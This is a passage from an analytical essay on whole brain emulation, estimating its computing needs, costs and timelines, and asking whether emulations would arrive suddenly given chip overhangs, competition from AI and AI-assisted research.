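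Special hardware has already beaten the memo's speed limit on small networks. *Constructive community race* (2025) cites a system that runs a model of a small patch of cortex 20 times faster than real time, and a design for connecting chips that is meant to reach 100 times. A whole brain would need vastly more chips, and signals would have to travel farther between them, so neither figure shows what speed a human emulation could reach.

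The counts above cover only chips that companies have already bought for AI, so they would not apply to custom chips. A project that wanted many copies at once might therefore choose ordinary AI chips, even if they were slower and used more power.

### If molecules have to be modelled

If an emulation has to include the brain's chemistry, existing hardware falls far short. The world's stock of 20 million H100s, at 67 trillion operations a second each, can do about $1.3\times10^{21}$ operations a second. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, one emulation that tracked small chemicals would need about 7,500 times that much computing power, and one that tracked proteins would need about 75,000 times.

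Existing simulations suggest the same. The memo describes a 2025 simulation by Bartol and colleagues of about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse sits. Simulating ten seconds of activity took about 2,400 hours on one processor core. Running the spine in real time would take the equivalent of 864,000 cores, and a human brain has 170 trillion synapses. Simulations that follow individual atoms are slower still. Zanichelli and colleagues say even the best hardware can simulate only a few microseconds of activity, whereas many relevant processes take milliseconds or seconds.

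If computing prices follow the slower trend, a billion-dollar project couldn't afford an emulation that models small chemicals until 2068, or one that models proteins until 2074. Both dates are at least twenty years after Schons's estimate for a first human emulation. Modelling more chemistry would also delay scanning and interpretation, but computing would probably still be the last obstacle.

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the computer updates every chemical 10,000 times a second, but it might not need to, even if molecules matter to the brain. Many of the changes involved in long-term learning take minutes or hours, and the memo suggests updating them once a second or less often. If that worked for all the proteins, the processing for that level would fall from $10^{26}$ to $10^{22}$ operations a second, the same as for electrical compartments. The emulation would still need ten million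 terabytes of memory, which would fill 125 million H100s, about six times the present stock. Engineers might keep the slow variables in cheaper storage, since the program would rarely need to read them.

Researchers could also simulate molecules in a few synapses, work out a simpler rule that gives the same results, and use only the rule in the emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues expect molecular simulations to help in this indirect way. The molecular simulations would then be part of interpretation, and the project would run them once instead of in every copy.

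Computing is therefore probably not the last obstacle if neurons need only a few compartments each and simple rules can stand in for the chemistry, but it probably is if the emulation has to track molecules. The case between these is the hardest to call. With 200 compartments per neuron instead of five, the neurons alone would need about $1.2\times10^{19}$ operations a second. Even with less precise arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, that would take about 90,000 chips, and today's stock could run about 200 emulations. With the roadmap's 10,000 compartments, each emulation would need nearly five million chips, and today's stock could run four.

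## Could emulation arrive gradually even with hardware to spare?

Even with enough chips to run thousands of copies, emulation would arrive suddenly only if a useful emulation appeared suddenly and those chips were available to run it.

### Success by degrees

There will be many first emulations, though the overhang argument treats the first as a single event. Schons expects a convincing fly or fish, then a mouse, then a generic human brain, and later still emulations of particular people. Even the fly is being emulated one part at a time. The model that predicts how flies feed and groom doesn't fly, socialise, learn or sing. Bostrom, as *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises him, thought a human emulation might also fall short, either by being humanlike without being anyone in particular or by doing some of the tasks people do while being alien in other ways.

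The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a reason to expect a long period of flawed human emulations. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so the rules for how neurons fire probably don't have to be perfect. The rules for learning seem much more delicate. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how they think. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore resemble the original person after years on the wrong medication, with a different temperament and a worse memory. The memo also considers a worse outcome, an emulation that is "effectively drunk or insane".

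An emulation that can't learn at all might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, so its owner could use it by restarting it for every question. But at the memo's price of $40,000 an hour, five minutes would cost about $3,300, so hardly anyone would use it that way.

Emulations could become useful gradually if they stayed coherent for longer each year. If the first one stayed coherent for an hour and modellers doubled that time every year, it would take a little over seven years to reach a working month of 160 hours. Employers could use emulations to answer customers' questions long before they could give one a research project.

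However, once emulations became good enough for a particular job, every copy could do it at once, whereas a profession normally grows one trainee at a time. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expected "fast and cheap replication" to help produce a sharp transition. With spare chips and steadily improving quality, emulations would probably enter the economy in a series of jumps, one for each kind of work. The first jump could be large if one level of quality was enough for many jobs. It might also come quickly, since a model with a hundred essential parts can go from useless to useful while each part improves only slightly.

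A participant in the reading group compared emulation to picking the lock on a store of advanced technology, where better lock-picking gets you nothing until the door opens, and then you have everything inside. Another participant replied that people can also learn useful principles from brains without copying them in detail, so there is a continuum between learning from brains and emulating them.

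The lock analogy works best for an emulation of a particular adult, whose skills come with the scan. It works less well for Schons's generic brain, which might have to learn its skills. If it needed twenty years of experience, the training would take four years at the memo's top speed of five times real time and cost about $1.4 billion. But the owner would only have to educate one emulation. After that, skilled copies would arrive as suddenly as if they had come from a scan of an engineer's brain.

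Finding work for the copies might take longer than making them. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) thought it could take months or years to get regulators' approval, learn how to sell emulations, and reorganise workplaces around them. Shulman replied that emulations could write books or design computer games for sale online, and customers needn't know who had made them. That would bring in money quickly, though the market for games is much smaller than the market for labour. The delays Hanson described seem likely to slow the effect on ordinary jobs, but they wouldn't slow a government that wanted emulations for its own research.

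Animal emulations would matter less to the economy. A drug company might pay for an emulated mouse, but emulated mice couldn't do human jobs, however many were run, so they wouldn't make the arrival of emulated human workers any more gradual.

### Buying understanding with computing power

Sandberg's simulation draws the level of detail at random, but a real project could choose it. If researchers didn't know how some types of cell process signals, for example, they might simulate the chemistry inside those cells and let it produce the right signals.

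If $g$ is the level of detail, the project would choose whichever $g$ gives the earliest date:

$$T = \min_g \ \max\big(T_{\text{scan}}(g),\ T_{\text{interpretation}}(g),\ T_{\text{compute}}(g)\big)$$

The dates in this table are invented. The fine model needs a thousand times as much computing as the coarse one, so a computer that can run it for the same price arrives 25 years later if the price of computing halves every 2.5 years.

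| Level of detail | Scanning | Interpretation | Computing | First emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 2045 | 2075 | 2032 | 2075 |
| Medium | 2050 | 2065 | 2045 | 2065 |
| Fine | 2055 | 2056 | 2057 | 2057 |

If the project used the coarse model, interpretation would come last, 43 years after computing, leaving an enormous overhang. With the fine model, it gets an emulation 18 years sooner, on a computer it can only just afford. When finer detail makes interpretation easier and computing harder, the best choice tends to be the level of detail at which both are ready at about the same time. Which of them comes last is then not a very interesting question.

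How far researchers can make this trade is uncertain. The memo estimates that a million laboratory measurements of how neurons change over time would cost about $100 million, and that a hundred million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. Each measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much to get from a molecular simulation. Simulating even the million measurements would therefore cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion at present, although each simulation would probably be more informative than an experiment.

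Those prices should fall with the price of computing. If they halve every 2.5 years, the simulations would cost between $100 million and $1 billion after 25 years, which a serious project could afford. A very large overhang would therefore partly limit itself, because researchers could use the surplus computing to finish interpretation.

Simulations can't replace all the laboratory work, though. Researchers still have to measure how fast the molecules react and how many there are, and according to the memo, they will probably need at least one batch of living neurons to check the results. A bigger computer also won't help if scanners can't record the relevant proteins.

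### Stripping out the detail afterwards

The trade removes the overhang before the first emulation but can create another soon after. Suppose a project runs the fine model in 2057 on a billion-dollar machine that can run only one emulation. Its engineers now have the first complete working brain model that they can alter and test. They replace some of the chemistry with simple rules, merge compartments that always behave alike, and check that the emulation still thinks normally. If they eventually reach the coarse model, each emulation will need a thousandth of the computing.

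| | First success | After a 1,000-fold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the machine | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Emulations it can run | 1 | 1,000 |
| Cost per emulation | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Overshoot | 0.001 | 1 |

If the work takes two years, engineers will have achieved, without buying more chips, what would have taken 25 years of falling chip prices.

The thousandfold figure is a guess, but it has some support. Hanson expected engineers to find savings on this scale by cutting corners. The memo cites an estimate by Carlsmith that $10^{15}$ operations a second might be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. That is about a thousandth of what the memo's own model needs, even after skipping idle synapses. One way to save this much computation would be *distillation*, training a smaller neural network to reproduce what the full emulation does.

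Memory would probably limit the saving. With 10,000 compartments per neuron, an emulation needs nearly five million H100s. Cutting the computation a thousandfold would reduce that to about 5,000, but storing the synapses would still take 20,000 to 40,000. The number of H100s needed would therefore fall only about 115- to 230-fold, unless engineers also found a way to store fewer synapses. The world's present stock could then run between 500 and 1,000 emulations, which is still a large jump from the four it could run without the cut.

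The speed of the jump depends on how long each change takes to test. Engineers could cut the cost a thousandfold by halving it ten times. If they had to watch the emulation for a month after each halving, the work would take at least ten months. If some kinds of damage appeared only after a year, the work could take ten years, or two years if the emulation ran at five times real time. With only one machine, they couldn't test many changes at once.

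Distillation has a similar problem. The memo guesses that imitating the next few seconds of somebody's responses might be fairly cheap, but is much less confident about copying how a person's beliefs change over months or years. The smaller network would need examples of such changes, which only the expensive emulation could provide. At the memo's prices and top speed, one year of the emulation's life would take ten weeks and cost about $70 million. The memo also points out that an emulated person would have to live through years of experience just to generate training data.

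Shulman thought that emulations could speed up the process by working on it themselves. In his equation, $s$ is the number of researcher-years spent improving the design, $h$ is the amount of hardware, and $e(s)$ is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h \, e(s)$$

If efficiency rises in proportion to the work already done, so that $e = ks$, the total work doubles every $\ln 2/(hk)$ years. Ten times as much hardware makes it double ten times as fast. If efficiency rises faster than that, each doubling takes less time than the last, which is Shulman's explosion. If Hanson is right that further savings soon become hard to find, $e$ levels off, and so does the number of researchers.

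The feedback would be weak at first if the project had enough hardware for only one emulation, because one emulated engineer would add little to a team of a thousand humans. If better software cut the hardware needed per emulation a thousandfold, a thousand emulated engineers would double the team, but by then the largest savings might already have been made. Shulman acknowledged that software improvements add little research power when hardware is scarce. The explosion he describes is much more plausible if there is plenty of spare hardware when the first emulation runs.

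Engineers also have every reason to look for ways to reduce the computing power an emulation needs before they can run a human one. If computing power is the obstacle, they will spend years trying to simplify models of mouse and monkey brains. Any simplification that also works for human brains would bring the first human emulation forward and leave fewer simplifications to find afterwards. The jump would be larger if interpretation had only just succeeded and nobody had yet had a working model to simplify.

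*Superintelligence 27*, another page from the reading group, suggests that inefficient emulations might leave less of a hardware overhang and so produce a slower transition. That would be true when the first emulation succeeded, but how long it stayed true would depend on how much of the inefficiency could be removed.

### Money for whatever lags

As computing gets cheaper, a finished emulation becomes more valuable to its owner. Investors should therefore become more willing to fund the missing pieces, and the dates when the obstacles are overcome should move closer together.

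In the invented example from the start, computing is ready in 2040, scanning in 2045 and interpretation in 2060. Suppose funders see that interpretation is far behind and move money to it from scanning, so that interpretation is ready in 2052 and scanning in 2050. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, the budget that would have bought 256 emulations in 2060 buys about 28 in 2052.

Funders can't do much about the date for computing, because companies buy chips for AI whatever happens in neuroscience.

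Interpretation may be the hardest of the three to speed up with money. The memo puts spending on emulation itself in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. A billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times that, but the field would first have to train people and set up laboratories, and the memo forecasts almost no benefit within five years. According to the memo, hardly anyone studies how neurons change over hours and days, so there are few existing projects to expand.

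More money also does little to speed up experiments that depend on one another's results. Ten six-month experiments run in sequence take five years, however rich the laboratory is. A funder could at least lose less time to dead ends by trying several approaches at once.

The history of brain recording is also discouraging. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that data collection capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, it would take about another 85 years before researchers could record every neuron in a human brain. Interpretation probably won't require such a recording, though, and generous funding might speed up progress.

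Funders may also reward success instead of paying for what is most needed. Schons thinks it would take around $100 million to emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons, $1 billion for the first mouse and tens of billions for the first human, and he makes the mouse conditional on success with the smaller brain. A funder who waited for each success before paying for the next stage would do nothing to help interpretation while it was stuck, but would have plenty to spend on scanning once interpretation worked. The dates when the obstacles fall would converge least in the case that most worries Sandberg, a long period without visible progress followed by a breakthrough.

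### Spare chips already have work

Under AI Impacts' definition, hardware counts towards an overhang only if people can divert it to other uses. The most suitable machines for emulation are now AI chips, which their owners bought to run AI.

According to the memo, the 20,000 H100s that one emulation needs could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. If future models need 100 chips each, the number falls to 200. Suppose an emulation needs $n_E$ chips and earns $v_E$ an hour, while a copy of the AI model needs $n_A$ chips and earns $v_A$. A profit-seeking owner will run the emulation only if

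$$\frac{v_E}{n_E} > \frac{v_A}{n_A}$$

With the memo's present figures, an hour of the emulation's work would have to be worth at least 1,250 times an hour of the AI's.

This condition doesn't depend on the price of chips. Cheaper chips will eventually make an emulation cheaper than a human worker, but they make AI cheaper by the same proportion, so they don't help emulations outbid AI for machines. To do that, an emulation has to become more efficient relative to AI, or do something that AI can't.

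A thousandfold saving would bring the emulation down to 20 chips, close to what an AI model uses now. It would then be competitive if its work was about as valuable. But AI developers would be looking for savings too, and according to the memo, emulations will probably never catch up. Much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with office work, but a faithful copy has to include it. For example, a leading AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents. An emulation would take several hours at $40,000 an hour, which is roughly a million times as much. The author admits that the comparison isn't entirely fair, and it would matter little for work that AI did badly.

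The problem remains even for a company that owns its chips. In his 2008 argument with Shulman, Hanson pointed out that a company that uses its own emulations for research gives up the rent it could have charged for them. Similarly, a company that runs an emulation on its own chips gives up what it could have earned by running AI on them. If AI could already do most jobs, emulations might first serve the few customers who specifically wanted a human, then spread only as fast as the savings allowed.

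Governments and AI companies might divert chips to emulation for reasons other than profit. One per cent of the present stock of chips could run either ten emulations or 12,500 to 25,000 copies of an AI model. A government that didn't trust its AI systems might prefer ten emulated scientists it did trust. If it seized half the stock, it could run 500 emulations.

The memo is also sceptical of this plan, because ordinary people using AI tools would be far cheaper than emulations and nobody would know how reliable the emulations were. Its author thinks emulations would matter most if governments had agreed to stop developing more advanced AI, and roughly guesses a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety and a 10% chance that, if so, such an agreement would be politically possible. This scenario matters here because the agreement would free many of the chips that companies use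 to train new models, although existing AI systems would still compete for them.

Competition from AI therefore makes it much less likely that emulations would suddenly replace human workers, since AI would probably have replaced many of them already. It has less effect on the likelihood of a sudden strategic use, which might need only a few hundred emulations and wouldn't have to make a profit. Demand for AI also makes a sudden arrival easier in one way, because without it there would be far fewer chips to divert to emulations.

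### If advanced AI comes first

If AI became better than people at science before anyone had emulated a human brain, it could help to finish the job.

The memo estimates how long that would take if such an AI existed tomorrow. Tracing neurons and designing experiments would take almost no effort, but the laboratory work would still have to be done.

| Step | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
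| Finding the rules of neurons | 3–12 months | Growing neurons, at 1–3 months per batch |
| Testing on a mouse | 2–4 months | Scanning a brain, emulating it and correcting mistakes |
| Scanning a person | 2–4 months | Preparing, staining and imaging the tissue |

These steps have to happen largely one after another. The memo estimates that they would take about six months in total if nearly everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year. A careful team might also want to test the method on monkeys.

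The first row depends on how many batches of neurons researchers need, which the memo assumes is two to four. If they needed ten, this step alone could take 10 to 30 months. Given how long simpler attempts on the worm have failed, four batches seems optimistic, even with a very capable AI choosing the experiments.

The last row depends on having the microscopes ready. Scanning a person in three months would take about 64,000 of them, four times as many as the memo's one-year scan would need. Factories could build them during the other work, but somebody would have to order them before knowing exactly what the scan should record.

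Schons is more doubtful about how much AI will help. He expects it to speed up some stages enormously, but not to multiply those gains through a process with "dozens of sequential dependencies and failure modes". His point is partly arithmetical. Suppose a project would take $T$ years without AI, and AI speeds up a fraction $p$ of the work by a factor $a$. The project then takes

$$T\left(1 - p + \frac{p}{a}\right)$$

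Schons's estimated date, the late 2040s, is about 22 years away. If AI did half of those years' work instantly, the rest would still take 11 years. AI would have to eliminate 95% of the time for the work to finish in about one year.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Schons was discussing whether recent progress in AI should change his forecast, and the memo quotes his doubts with approval in discussing the years before advanced AI. The memo's short timetable assumes a project with around $10 billion for equipment, whereas much of the delay in Schons's forecast comes from small budgets and scattered laboratories. Still, his objection applies to both forecasts. Nobody knows what fraction of the remaining work is waiting for tissue, and finishing in a year is possible only if that fraction is very small.

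AI would change the order in which the obstacles fall. Interpretation has been the most likely to finish last for technical reasons, but if AI solved the intellectual part of it, mostly physical work would remain. Scanning a human brain would then probably finish last, because a responsible team wouldn't cut up a person's brain until the method had worked on a mouse. It would finish months after the other steps instead of decades, so the wait would add almost nothing to the overhang. Any large surplus of chips would already exist because companies had built them for AI.

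The arrival itself could be extremely sudden. The first mouse emulation might come only a few months before the first human one, whereas Schons expects a gap of a decade or more. AI engineers could start simplifying the human model immediately. Very few people would serve as templates for emulations, since even 64,000 microscopes could scan only about four people a year.

Such an arrival might still change little. In Hanson's 1994 scenario of a sharp transition, uploads explicitly come before human-level AI, so the copies enter an economy in which only humans can do most of the work. If AI comes first, cheaper and far more numerous workers are already available, and the thousandth emulation matters mainly to people who care that it is human.
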